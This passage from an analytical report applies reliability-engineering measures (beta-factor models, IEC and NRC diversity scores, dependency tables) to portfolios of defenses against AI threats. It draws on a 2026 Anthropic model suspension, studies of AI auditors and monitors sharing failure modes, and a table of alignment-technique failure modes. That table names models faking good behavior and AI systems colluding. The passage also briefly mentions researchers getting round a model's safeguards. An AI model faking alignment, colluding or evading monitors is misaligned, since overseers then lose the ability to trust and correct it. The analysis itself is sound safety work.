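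A widely used successor is in IEC 61508-6, part of an international standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission. According to the summary by IEC (2010), an annex sets out how to quantify common-cause failures of hardware. Hauge and colleagues describe its checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β between 0.5 and 5 percent for the logic unit that makes decisions, or between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for devices such as valves. The questions fall into eight groups:

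| Group | What the assessor looks at |
|---|---|
| Separation | Whether the components are physically apart |
| Diversity and redundancy | Different technology, design or maintenance staff |
| Complexity and maturity | How simple and well tried the design is |
| Analysis and feedback | Whether designers study possible failures and use field data |
| Procedures | How staff maintain and test the system |
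| Competence | Training and safety culture |
| Environmental control | Temperature, humidity and who has access |
| Environmental testing | Whether the equipment has passed tests under harsh conditions |

A diversity score is therefore already one of the inputs to β. An engineer using this checklist asks some of the same questions as an assessor rating defenses on Stirling's attributes, but also gives credit for measures that would protect identical components. For example, two copies of one detector could get a lower β if their operators were better trained.

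A related scoring system shows how an engineer might weigh these measures against each other. *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, an appendix to the textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, lists maximum points in two columns. In the first, pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical or pneumatic one earns up to 100 points, and pairing a computer with hard-wired electronics earns up to 70. Putting programmable channels in separate rooms or buildings earns up to 95, almost as much as the greatest difference in technology.

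The points in such checklists come largely from expert judgment, as do the weights in a diversity score. But a checklist leads to a β, which engineers can test against field data. SINTEF's data contradicted the IEC checklist. SINTEF's suggested values, all for sensors, valves and similar devices, range from 11 to 20 percent, while the checklist cannot give more than 10 percent for such devices. Stirling's D does not predict failure rates, so counting failures could not show that an assessor had weighted the attributes wrongly.

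Hauge and colleagues also found the IEC checklist insensitive. A plant usually has to improve its answers to several questions before β changes, so separating two components better may leave β the same. They wrote their own checklists for each type of equipment and based the weights partly on the causes they had found. For shutdown valves, design accounts for 45 percent of the weight, operation and maintenance for 35 percent, and environment for 20 percent.

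### How the US nuclear regulator scores diversity

The problem is severe in digital reactor controls, because one software error can disable every copy of a safety system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already had a method for deciding whether a design needed diversity, but individual reviewers had to judge whether a proposed design had enough. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010) offers a way to score a design's diversity.

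The method compares two systems meant to back each other up. It has 25 criteria, grouped under seven attributes: basic technology, equipment manufacturer, processing hardware, function, life cycle (the companies and people who build and test the system), the signals the system senses, and its logic or software. The criteria within each attribute are ranked by how effective engineers consider them. From most to least effective, the criteria are worth 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167 if an attribute has three, and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 if it has four.

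Each attribute also has a weight, which depends on how often 15 existing designs and published positions used its criteria. The sources include nuclear plants in eight countries and territories, two urban rail systems and a chemical industry example. The assessor adds the points within each attribute, multiplies by the attribute's weight and adds the results. NRC gives a sample worksheet, which works out like this:

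| Attribute | Differences between the two systems | Points | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Different purpose or control logic | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Life cycle | Different companies, designers and testers | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.478 |
| Signal | Separate sets of similar sensors | 0.167 | 0.867 | 0.145 |
| Logic | Different algorithms and operating environments | 0.600 | 0.733 | 0.440 |

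The contributions add up to 1.26. The assessor divides this by 2.71, the average for the 15 reference strategies, and gets a final score of 0.47, less than half the average. A typical backup system for reactors built by Westinghouse scored 1.07, and the NRC took this as support for using the average as a benchmark. A newly proposed backup system scored 1.24, which the NRC took as support for its conclusion that the design had enough diversity.

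Neither the weights nor the benchmark is based on failure rates. The method assumes that when engineers often use a kind of diversity, they do so because it works. That is plausible in an industry with long experience, but they might also choose it because it is cheap or familiar. A score above 1 therefore means that a design has more of the usual kinds of diversity than the average reference design, but the score does not give the probability that both systems will fail.

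Small choices in the method also have large effects. The 15 strategies used the technology criteria 15 times in total and the manufacturer criteria just as often, yet technology has a weight of 1 and manufacturer has a weight of 0.25. The weights differ because the method treats the technology criteria as alternatives but assumes that a design could meet all four manufacturer criteria at once. But any two pieces of equipment come either from the same manufacturer or from different ones. If the method treated the manufacturer criteria as alternatives too, both attributes would have a weight of 1. A funder that adapted the method for AI defenses would face the same choice in deciding how much a change of vendor is worth.

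The regulator's own guidance did cite the method. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) tells reviewers how to assess protection against shared failures from hidden design defects. NRC staff named NUREG/CR-7007 as one of the guidance's references when they replied to public comments on an edition of it.

### Components that differ, and causes that affect only some of them

The basic beta-factor model treats all components as interchangeable. Rausand lists the symmetry assumptions behind many common-cause models: all components have the same failure rate, any two combinations with the same number of failures are equally likely, and removing some components does not change the failure chances of the rest. These assumptions are reasonable for four identical valves on one pipe, but not for a mix of patching, DNA-synthesis screening and network monitoring.

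Suppose a detector misses one fake in a hundred and a team of human reviewers misses one in ten. A single β of 0.1 can't apply to both, because it would give the same event, a shared cause defeating both defenses, a probability of one in a thousand based on the detector's miss rate and one in a hundred based on the reviewers'.

The solution is to fix the probability of the shared event, s, and give each component its own beta factor:

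βᵢ = s / pᵢ

If s is 0.001, the detector's β is 0.1 and the reviewers' is 0.01. The all-fail rate is 0.001 plus the product of the two independent parts, 0.009 and 0.099, or about 0.0019. The shared event makes every component fail, so it cannot be more likely than the failure of the most reliable one. A weak component grouped with a much stronger one therefore always has a low β, even if it shares its weaknesses with other weak components.

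The basic model also assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. In SINTEF's records, shared causes often disabled only some of the components. The Norwegian industry's method therefore defines β for pairs, as the chance that when one component fails, the other fails with it, and applies correction factors to larger groups. Other models, such as the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, have separate parameters for causes that affect two components, three components and so on.

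These models can change the answer in either direction. Take three detectors with the same p of 0.01 and β of 0.1 as before. Suppose that half of each detector's shared failures affect all three, and the other half affect only one other detector:

| | All three fail | At least two fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every shared cause affects all three | 0.00100 | 0.00124 |
| Half of the shared failures affect only two | 0.00051 | 0.00149 |

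The basic model overstates the risk by a factor of two if one working detector is enough to catch a fake, but understates it if the funder relies on a majority vote, which requires two working detectors. Before choosing a model, the engineer therefore needs to know how many defenses have to keep working. Estimating each extra parameter also requires its own failure records.

### An AI auditor that shares parts with the system it audits

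Two groups of researchers applied the beta factor to AI systems in 2026. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, consider a company that uses one AI agent to match invoices with orders and another to audit the first. If both run on the same AI model, the auditor may miss the same faults as the first agent.

They list the components that the two agents might share, such as the model, the data used to train its behavior, the software tools, the safety filters and the hosting. Each shared component has some probability of making both agents miss a fault. The probability that at least one of them does so is:

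s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃) …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the probabilities for the individual components, and β is s divided by p, the overall probability that an agent misses a fault. In an invented example, the component probabilities are 3 percent for the model, 1 percent for the tools and 0.5 percent for the hosting. Then s is about 4.5 percent, and if each agent misses 10 percent of faults, β is 0.45. Moving the auditor to an unrelated model lowers s to 1.5 percent and β to 0.15, provided that the auditor still misses 10 percent of faults overall. The formula links β directly to a list of dependencies, unlike a score based on general differences.

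Ghanem and Al-Bander do not estimate the probability for each component, and say that nobody can at present. They assign a β to each of four levels of sharing instead, and assume that each agent misses 10 percent of faults:

| What the auditor shares with the agent | Assumed β | Chance that it catches a fault the agent missed | Lowest miss rate that adding similar auditors can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
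| The same model, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Tools, filters or hosting, with a different version of the model | 0.70 | 29.0% | 7.0% |
| At most a cloud host, with another vendor's model and tools | 0.46 | 50.9% | 4.6% |
| No component that learns from data | 0.05 | 85.9% | 0.5% |

A fully independent auditor would catch 90 percent of the faults that the agent missed, so 1 percent of all faults would escape both. In the first three rows, no number of auditors of the same kind could do as well as one independent auditor. None of the four arrangements is fully independent, so with a single auditor, 4.9 percent of faults would escape in the third row and 1.4 percent in the fourth.

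None of the values of β comes from observing audits. The two highest are assumptions. The 0.05 is the top of the range that the IEC standard gives for diverse programmable electronics. Only the 0.46 is based on a measurement of AI systems, and only indirectly. Another team found that nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent judges. That implies a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges' errors, which Ghanem and Al-Bander convert into a β of 0.46. The judges were rating AI-generated text, and Ghanem and Al-Bander call the transfer to audits "indicative, not established".

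The correlation also doesn't establish the lowest possible miss rate. Ghanem and Al-Bander, crediting a critic named Toeda, compare two explanations that fit the same data on pairs of reviewers. If the correlation comes from faults that every reviewer is certain to miss, nine reviewers miss 4.6 percent of faults. If faults vary in difficulty but none is impossible to catch, nine reviewers miss only 0.9 percent, and adding more reviewers keeps lowering the rate. The lowest possible miss rate is therefore at most 4.6 percent. Telling the two explanations apart would take data on at least three reviewers at a time.

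Their claim that a less similar auditor catches more faults is therefore much better supported than any of their percentages, although the claim follows from how they built the model. They also assume that reviewers with no shared components fail independently, but experiments with separately written software give reason to doubt this.

### Three language-model agents and a majority vote

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) first measured the failures of three language-model agents. Each agent read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for nine substances. The agents read each page ten times, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the official list exactly.

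No agent failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the seven substances with multiple statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed 7 of 69, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that an organization can run locally, failed 30 of 70. A majority vote then decided which statements to keep.

The three agents differ too much to share one β, so Tunctürk and colleagues in effect gave each agent its own. They defined the shared part of the failure probability as a fraction of the strongest agent's and treated the rest of each agent's failures as independent. They did not measure this fraction, so they tried values from 0 to 1. They also assumed that 80 percent of real requests would involve substances with more than one hazard statement, and tried several probabilities that the voting step itself would fail.

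They estimated that the group would fail on 3.6 to 6.2 percent of requests if the voting step failed once in a thousand requests and there were no shared failures. The range for the best agent alone was 0.05 to 3.6 percent. Voting protected against the worst agent but did not clearly beat the best one, because the two weaker agents could outvote it. If the voting step failed on 5 percent of requests, the group would have little or no advantage even over the middle agent.

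Raising the shared fraction from 0 to 1 moved the upper end of the group's range only from 6.2 to 7.2 percent. Shared causes could still be important. The strongest agent almost never failed, so even a fraction of 1 allows very few shared failures. At the upper estimates for the harder substances, shared failures would make up about 6 percent of Qwen's failures. The model also has no term for a cause that affects Gemini and Qwen but not GPT-5-mini, although such a cause could be enough to lose the vote.

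The recorded runs are little evidence of whether the two weaker agents share such a cause. If they had failed independently, both should have been wrong in about three runs, but this never happened. However, repeated readings of one page are not separate tests. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance and Qwen's from three others. With seven substances in total, one picked at random would fall outside Qwen's three four times in seven. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance as one test, the ranges for the group and the best agent became wide enough to overlap.

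The only error in the voted answers came from a situation the model leaves out. A call to Gemini had failed for technical reasons, so the two remaining agents had to agree, and one of them omitted a hazard statement. The paper proposes estimating the shared fraction from the agents' disagreements on inputs not used in the original tests, and it says a larger study would need more substances.

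## Scoring defenses by what they depend on

Anyone who calculates D must first decide which differences between defenses count. Stirling leaves the choice to each assessor. For energy, he mentions the form and origin of fuels, the geography of extraction and transport, and the infrastructure a technology needs. A reliability engineer would count only the differences that keep one cause from disabling two defenses.

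The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Stirling's formula accepts any attributes, so an assessor can rate defenses on what they need in order to work. Two defenses that need the same thing share what Rausand calls a coupling factor. A score that uses dependencies as its attributes should suit both camps, though it suits the engineer less well than one might expect.

### Building the dependency table

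The assessor makes a table with one row for each defense and one column for each dependency, then marks what each defense needs. In the invented example below, each of the six defenses gets a sixth of the budget.

Two of the defenses protect computer systems. AI vulnerability finding uses a model to search code for flaws, and endpoint detection uses software on laptops and servers to watch for signs of an attack. DNA-order screening and wastewater sequencing, which reads the genetic material in sewage, deal with biological misuse. Signed media credentials and synthetic-media detection deal with deception.

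| Defense | AI model | Cloud host | Threat feed | Sequence database | Public funding | Certificate authority | Device makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vulnerability finding | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | |
| Endpoint detection | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| DNA-order screening | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Wastewater sequencing | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Signed media credentials | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Synthetic-media detection | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | |
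| **Defenses lost if it fails** | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A threat feed is a regularly updated list of known malicious files and addresses. A certificate authority certifies the keys used for digital signatures, and device makers have to build signing into cameras and phones.

The assessor then turns overlap into distance:

dᵢⱼ = 1 − (dependencies that i and j share) / (all dependencies of i and j)

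Between them, vulnerability finding and endpoint detection depend on a model, a cloud host and a threat feed. They share one of these three dependencies, so their distance is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3.

Statisticians call this the Jaccard distance. It suits dependencies better than the straight-line distance Stirling used, which counts a dependency that neither defense has as a similarity. Vulnerability finding and wastewater sequencing share no dependency, but the straight-line method puts them 0.76 apart instead of 1, because neither needs a threat feed, a certificate authority or device makers.

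With equal shares, multiplying the two shares of any pair gives 1/36, so D is the sum of the distances divided by 36:

| What the pair shares | Number of pairs | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| One dependency out of three | 6 | 2/3 | 4 |
| Both dependencies | 1 | 0 | 0 |

D is 12/36, or 0.33. The most that six equally funded defenses can score is 15/36, or 0.42.

The last step is to find the *widest dependency*, the one whose loss disables the largest share of the portfolio. Here it is the cloud host. An outage there would stop four of the six defenses, including at least one against each threat.

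### Why D can miss a shared cloud host

Now suppose an assessor ignores dependencies and sets the distance between two defenses to 0 if they have the same threat label and 1 otherwise. The three pairs with matching labels add nothing, the other twelve add 1 each, and D is again 12/36.

The match is a coincidence, because labels and dependencies give different results for individual pairs, and these differences cancel out across all fifteen pairs. Vulnerability finding and synthetic-media detection run on the same model and the same cloud, but their labels make them as different as two defenses can be. Signed credentials and synthetic-media detection count as identical by label, although they share no dependency.

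Scoring defenses by their dependencies instead of their labels corrects the individual distances, but a funder who looked only at the total, D, would learn nothing from the change. D combines all the pairs into one figure, and more than half the pairs in this portfolio share no dependencies, which hides the concentration in the rest.

The score also responds to changes in ways that don't match the exposure to the cloud:

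| Change to the invented portfolio | D | Defenses lost with the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12/36 | 4 |
| DNA screening moves to its own servers | 13/36 | 3 |
| Synthetic-media detection moves to its own servers | 13.3/36 | 3 |
| Synthetic-media detection switches to a different model | 12.7/36 | 4 |
| The assessor also lists a separate staff team for each defense | 13.3/36 | 4 |

In the two rows with a move, the assessor lists the new servers as a dependency, since they can fail too.

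The last row is the most worrying because D rises even though the portfolio hasn't changed. Each defense already needed its staff, and the row only adds the teams to the table. This raises D by more than moving DNA screening off the cloud does, because each need unique to one defense dilutes the needs it shares with others. An agency could therefore raise its score by describing its defenses in more detail. Extra detail of this kind doesn't change the widest dependency.

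The difference in D between the two moves is also questionable. Both leave three defenses on the cloud, but D is higher after moving synthetic-media detection. When each defense has two needs, sharing one lowers a pair's distance from 1 to 2/3, and sharing both lowers it to 0, so D increases a lot when a move separates two defenses with identical needs. If all dependencies are equally likely to fail, an engineer would expect the second shared need to add about as much risk of joint failure as the first. An assessor who agreed could divide the number of shared needs by two, the number each defense has, instead of by the number of distinct needs in the pair. Both moves would then give a D of 12.5/36.

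### The model that US defenders lost in June 2026

Recent events give some guidance on which columns to include. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's listed launch partners include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Microsoft, which sell competing security products, and Amazon Web Services and Google, which rent out computing power. All of them were using the same model in their defensive work.

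Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in early June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to keep both from all foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Some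 US organizations got Mythos 5 back two weeks later, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1.

Defenders objected at once. More than a hundred executives told the administration in a letter that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Parts of the National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5, according to two unnamed sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though one of them said that the agency might still have earlier versions.

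These accounts describe lost access and interrupted tests, not attacks that succeeded because a defense was missing. The two models had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says its other models were unaffected. A similar order would probably do more damage once security companies have built the model into their products, which they have since begun to do.

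The cause was also a hazard that few engineers would have listed. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government responded with an export control. A funder with a dependency table could have spotted the risk without foreseeing any of this, just by seeing that several of its defenses used the same model.

Counting contracts would not have shown that defenses depended on the same model. Customers could reach Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. A funder whose defenses used the model through three different clouds would have counted three suppliers, but would have lost access to the model through all of them.

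### How broad each column should be

The June order also shows that it matters how broadly the assessor defines each column. A column for the underlying model fit this event, because one order could remove both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while Anthropic's other models stayed available. Separate columns for the two would have hidden that shared risk, and a single column for Anthropic would have overstated the loss. A bankruptcy or a break-in at the company would require the company-wide column.

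In the invented portfolio, the assessor could make the columns narrower or broader in several ways:

| Columns | D | Widest dependency |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud column splits into two hosts, one serving vulnerability finding and synthetic-media detection, the other serving endpoint detection and DNA screening | 13.3/36 | Four dependencies tie, at 2 of 6 defenses |
| As in the original table | 12/36 | Cloud host, 4 of 6 |
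| One company supplies both the model and the cloud, so they share a column | 11.3/36 | That company, 4 of 6 |
| The model, cloud host, threat feed, certificate authority and device makers are all American and share a column | 6.7/36 | American suppliers, 5 of 6 |

D ranges from 0.19 to 0.37 depending on how broadly the columns are defined, even though the defenses stay the same. All of these tables are valid, but they suit different failures. Narrow columns are appropriate for studying an outage at one cloud host, and the broadest columns for studying a change in American law.

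Stirling's advice to run the formula once under each viewpoint works well here if possible failures replace people's opinions. The assessor would make one table for technical outages, another for the loss of a company and a third for the actions of a government, and report the widest dependency in each. Listing a model and its maker in the same table would be a mistake, because two defenses that share the model also share its maker and would get two marks in common for one fact.

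Defenses can share detection methods as well as suppliers. Most screening tools look for similarity to known pathogens and toxins, and *Beyond sequence similarity* warns that AI-designed sequences might evade such checks. Tools from different makers can therefore miss the same threats. An assessor can record this overlap in a column for the detection method.

For the remaining columns, an assessor could start from Rausand's typical coupling factors and the shared components in Ghanem and Al-Bander's study of AI auditors. No list will be complete, so Stirling's broader idea of difference is still useful. Two defenses that come from different disciplines, countries and methods may also differ in ways nobody thought to list. A funder could calculate a second score from these general attributes, as long as it doesn't treat a high score as proof that the defenses share no dependencies.

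### Weights and fallbacks

So far every mark has counted the same, although a defense may be more likely to lose its cloud host than its certificate authority, or may lose it for longer. An assessor can give each column a weight and replace the counts in the distance formula with sums of weights. If the cloud counts three times as much as any other dependency, vulnerability finding and endpoint detection share 3 points out of 5, and their distance falls from 0.67 to 0.4. D for the whole portfolio falls to 10.8/36.

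Weighting also makes D more sensitive to the problem. With the cloud at triple weight, moving DNA screening to its own servers, which have the normal weight, raises D by 1.7/36, compared with 1/36 without weighting. But weighting also raises the distance between DNA screening and wastewater sequencing from 0.67 to 0.8, because only one of them uses the cloud and the cloud now makes up more of the pair's total weight. The distance rises even though the two are still just as exposed to an error in the sequence database they share.

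An engineer would want the weights to reflect how likely each dependency is to fail. But a funder with good estimates of those probabilities could enter them in a failure model such as Ghanem and Al-Bander's and would not need distances. Without such estimates, the assessor can only try a range of weights and see whether the same defenses keep appearing as near-duplicates.

Marks can also be partial, because a defense with a substitute ready doesn't stop when it loses a supplier. The June order illustrates this. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including some from other companies, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon researchers' test. Anthropic was arguing against the order and had an interest in that result. If it is right, a defender who used Fable 5 to find routine flaws like these could have switched to another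 model with little loss.

Suppose endpoint detection can do half of its work without the cloud, so the assessor gives it a cloud mark of 0.5. For each pair of defenses, the smaller of the two marks counts as shared and the larger goes into the total. D rises to 12.5/36, and an outage at the cloud host disables the equivalent of 3.5 defenses instead of 4.

A fallback should get this credit only if it would survive the same event. Switching to an older Claude model would have worked in June 2026, but not if all of Anthropic had gone offline. Staff also need to have practiced the switch, since a substitute that nobody has tried may fail when several defenses depend on it.

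### Suppliers that the funder cannot identify

Security companies are increasingly building AI models into their products, where buyers never see the models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that many of its partners already sell security products built on Claude Opus, another Anthropic model. These products help staff sort alerts, identify threats and fix flaws. Anthropic was working with partners to add Mythos 5, which would run in the background, and customers would receive only a result, such as a suggested patch.

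This design is meant to improve safety, since a customer who can't give the model instructions can't ask it to write an attack. But a hospital that buys two such products from two vendors may not know that both run on Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, raises the same difficulty, warning companies that a restricted model may be embedded in internal tools, autonomous agents, or any system that automatically routes prompts or data to it.

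If the assessor leaves a cell blank because the supplier is unknown, the calculation treats the defense as free of that dependency. In the invented portfolio, suppose that nobody can say whether the wastewater laboratory's software and the certificate authority also run on the shared cloud:

| Assumption | D | Defenses lost with the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Neither runs on it | 12/36 | 4 |
| Only the laboratory's software does | 10.9/36 | 5 |
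| Both do | 9.7/36 | 6 |

In the worst case, one outage disables the whole portfolio, yet D is 0.27, almost two thirds of the highest possible score for six defenses. Someone comparing this with a score of 0.33 probably wouldn't guess that the lower-scoring portfolio has a single point of failure.

Some dependencies are indirect. Signed credentials need the certificate authority, and the authority needs a cloud host, so an assessor who asks only what each defense buys will miss the dependency on the cloud. Following every chain to its end would take too long, but it is worth asking each major supplier which models and hosts it relies on. A funder could put that question in its contracts and require notice when the answer changes. Until it has the answers, it should give D as a range and count unknown suppliers as shared when it looks for the widest dependency.

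### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways they can fail

A table can also record the conditions under which defenses fail instead of what they need. Dung and Mai made such a table for techniques meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. They call a condition a failure mode if it creates a non-negligible chance that a technique will fail.

Three of the seven techniques train a model on feedback about its answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses feedback from people, its variant RLAIF uses feedback from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalization uses feedback from a less capable supervisor. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Iterated amplification has a person break hard tasks into easier ones for weak AI systems,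 then trains a stronger system on the combined work. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

Dung and Mai filled in the 49 cells by argument, drawing on published research. They reasoned, for example, that RLHF breaks down for very capable systems because people cannot judge answers far beyond their own abilities. They judged it safe from collusion between AI systems because all the feedback comes from people. Their table gives these totals:

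| Failure mode | Techniques exposed, out of 7 | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A model that behaved well in training behaves dangerously in new situations | 6 | 0 |
| AI abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behavior | 4 | 0 |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | 4 | 0 |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | 4 | 0 |
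| AI systems collude | 3 | 1 |
| Developers will not accept the cost of the technique | 2 | 1 |

The three feedback techniques share almost all their failure modes. Dung and Mai argue that this is largely because all three depend on the same standard sequence of training steps. These techniques are also the cheapest to adopt, so a developer who adds safety measures in order of cost may end up with three that fail under the same conditions.

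AI debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because the only failure mode they share is dangerous behavior in new situations. They are 0.83 apart on the distance scale used above, compared with 0 for RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization. Dung and Mai call for research on whether debate can work within standard training, so that developers could use the two together. More generally, Dung and Mai would often favor a technique that fails under unusual conditions over a more reliable one that duplicates the rest.

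If the unclear cells count as no exposure and each technique gets an equal share, D for all seven is 0.27, out of a possible 0.43. The score again barely reflects that one failure mode affects six of the seven. That overlap is less alarming than a shared cloud host, because a failure mode only gives a technique some chance of failing, while an outage stops any defense that has no fallback.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain", and inconsistencies between their table and text are a good reason to treat it that way. In the table, they mark iterated amplification as safe from faked good behavior and from collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They call the technique promising partly because it has among the fewest failure modes, but if the text is right, it has four instead of two and no longer belongs in that group. They also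 state in the text that extreme capabilities are a failure mode for Scientist AI, but mark that cell as unclear in the table.

Their choice of failure modes also affects how much overlap they find. They deliberately chose general modes that could apply to many techniques and left out specific ones, such as the possibility that falsehoods are as easy to argue for as truths, which threatens only debate. Adding specific modes would make the techniques look more different, just as listing separate staff teams raised D in the invented portfolio, but it would not reduce the number of techniques exposed to dangerous behavior in new situations.

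A funder could cheaply improve the exercise by having several experts fill in the same table separately. Their disagreements would show where the overlap is a matter of opinion and where an experiment would be most useful.

### Published uses of the score

A search of the preprint server arXiv on December 4, 2026, found no study that applies Stirling's score to defenses against AI threats. One search of one database can't rule one out, but it suggests that a funder who wants to score defenses this way has no established set of attributes to copy and no earlier results for comparison.

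*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) uses the score to measure the diversity of topics in AI research. It bases the distance between two topics on how often they occur in the same article, then repeats the calculation with other ways of computing distance and of assigning articles to topics. A funder could run the same check on a score for defenses, but would need different data, because how often two defenses appear in the same paper reveals little about whether they run on the same cloud. *Measuring Diversity of Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (2020) notes that researchers still dispute the score's validity. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) uses variety, balance and disparity to organize the many ways researchers in that field measure diversity.

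The closest work on AI defenses uses a different measure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a "defensive monoculture", in which financial firms rely on AI monitors that are alike. Each monitor's readings contain random error with variance σ², and r is the correlation between the errors of any two monitors. Combining more monitors of the same kind reduces the error variance, but never below rσ². Only monitors built on different foundations can remove that floor, because they bring r close to zero. The floor resembles the limit βp in the beta-factor model. A dependency table can show which pairs of monitors are likely to have a high r, but it doesn't give a formula for converting the number of shared dependencies into r.

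## Whether pairwise scores show the chance that all defenses fail

An assessor can convert a beta factor into a distance and back for two defenses that are alike and seldom fail. With three or more defenses, the figures for every pair are not enough to determine how often all of them fail together.

### Turning a beta factor into a distance

The correlation between two defenses' failures is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail at the same time. The two deepfake detectors used earlier to explain the basic beta-factor model each miss one fake in a hundred and have a β of 0.1. The correlation between their misses is 0.099, almost the same as β.

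In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model of AI auditors, the correlation equals β times one minus the probability that a defense fails for reasons of its own. The correlation is therefore close to β if failures are rare. For defenses that fail half the time, it is only about half of β, so a β of 0.1 would give a correlation of about 0.05.

An assessor can therefore set the distance between two reliable defenses to 1 − β and interpret Stirling's score, Q, in terms of failure. Suppose that all the defenses fail equally often, and that one of them, picked with probability proportional to its funding, has failed. Then 1 − Q is the average share of the budget that goes to failed defenses, including that one. For ten equally funded defenses with a β of 0.1 between every pair, 1 − Q is 0.19, of which the failed defense contributes 0.10 and the other nine contribute 0.09, a tenth of their combined share.

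A dependency table can supply these values of β if every dependency is equally likely to fail, failures are rare, and losing any one dependency stops the defense. β is then the number of dependencies that two defenses share divided by the number that each has. If each has three dependencies and they share one, β is 1/3. The Jaccard distance from the previous section gives this pair a similarity of 1/5, because it divides by the pair's five distinct dependencies. An assessor who wants D to describe failures should use 1/3. For the six-defense portfolio, this method gives a 1 − Q of 0.39, so when one defense fails, defenses that receive 39 percent of the budget fail on average.

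Converting β to a distance is less straightforward when two defenses fail at different rates, because each has its own β and the distance has to be one number for the pair. For example, the detector had a β of 0.1 and the human reviewers paired with it had a β of 0.01. An assessor could instead subtract the correlation between their failures from 1. That correlation is about 0.03, which falls between the two betas.

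### Effective numbers

High values of D are hard to interpret because they lie close together. Four equally funded defenses with nothing in common score 0.375, and a hundred score 0.495. Someone who saw only those scores might not guess that the second portfolio had 25 times as many defenses.

The *effective number* solves this. It is the number of equally funded, wholly distinct defenses that would have the same score, and it equals 1/(1 − Q), which is 4 and 100 for these two portfolios. *How to partition diversity* (2014) endorses the ecologist Lou Jost's argument that every measure of diversity should be an effective number, because such measures behave as people expect. For example, pooling two equally diverse collections that have nothing in common doubles the effective number.

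Changing the scale can also make scores look further apart. Leydesdorff found the Rao-Stirling scores of twenty cities, which ranged from 0.50 to 0.83, too close together. As effective numbers, the same scores range from 2 to almost 6.

Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold published a general formula for effective numbers in 2012. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies it to the places that AI image generators depict. With zᵢⱼ as the similarity between defenses i and j, equal to 1 − dᵢⱼ, the effective number is:

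N = ( Σ pᵢ (Σ zᵢⱼ pⱼ)^(q − 1) )^(1/(1 − q))

The inner sum is the average similarity between defense i and the defense funded by a randomly picked pound. It is high if defense i has many near-duplicates or a large budget of its own. The user chooses the order q. A low q gives more weight to small and unusual defenses, and a high q to large and typical ones. At q = 2, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − Q).

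*Spread* (2012) notes that the result always lies between 1 and the number of types. If the defenses are wholly distinct, the formula gives the older Hill numbers, which use only the shares. At q = 2, the Hill number is one divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) also links Q to the squared shares. Accounting for similarity can only lower the effective number, although the study of image generators states the reverse.

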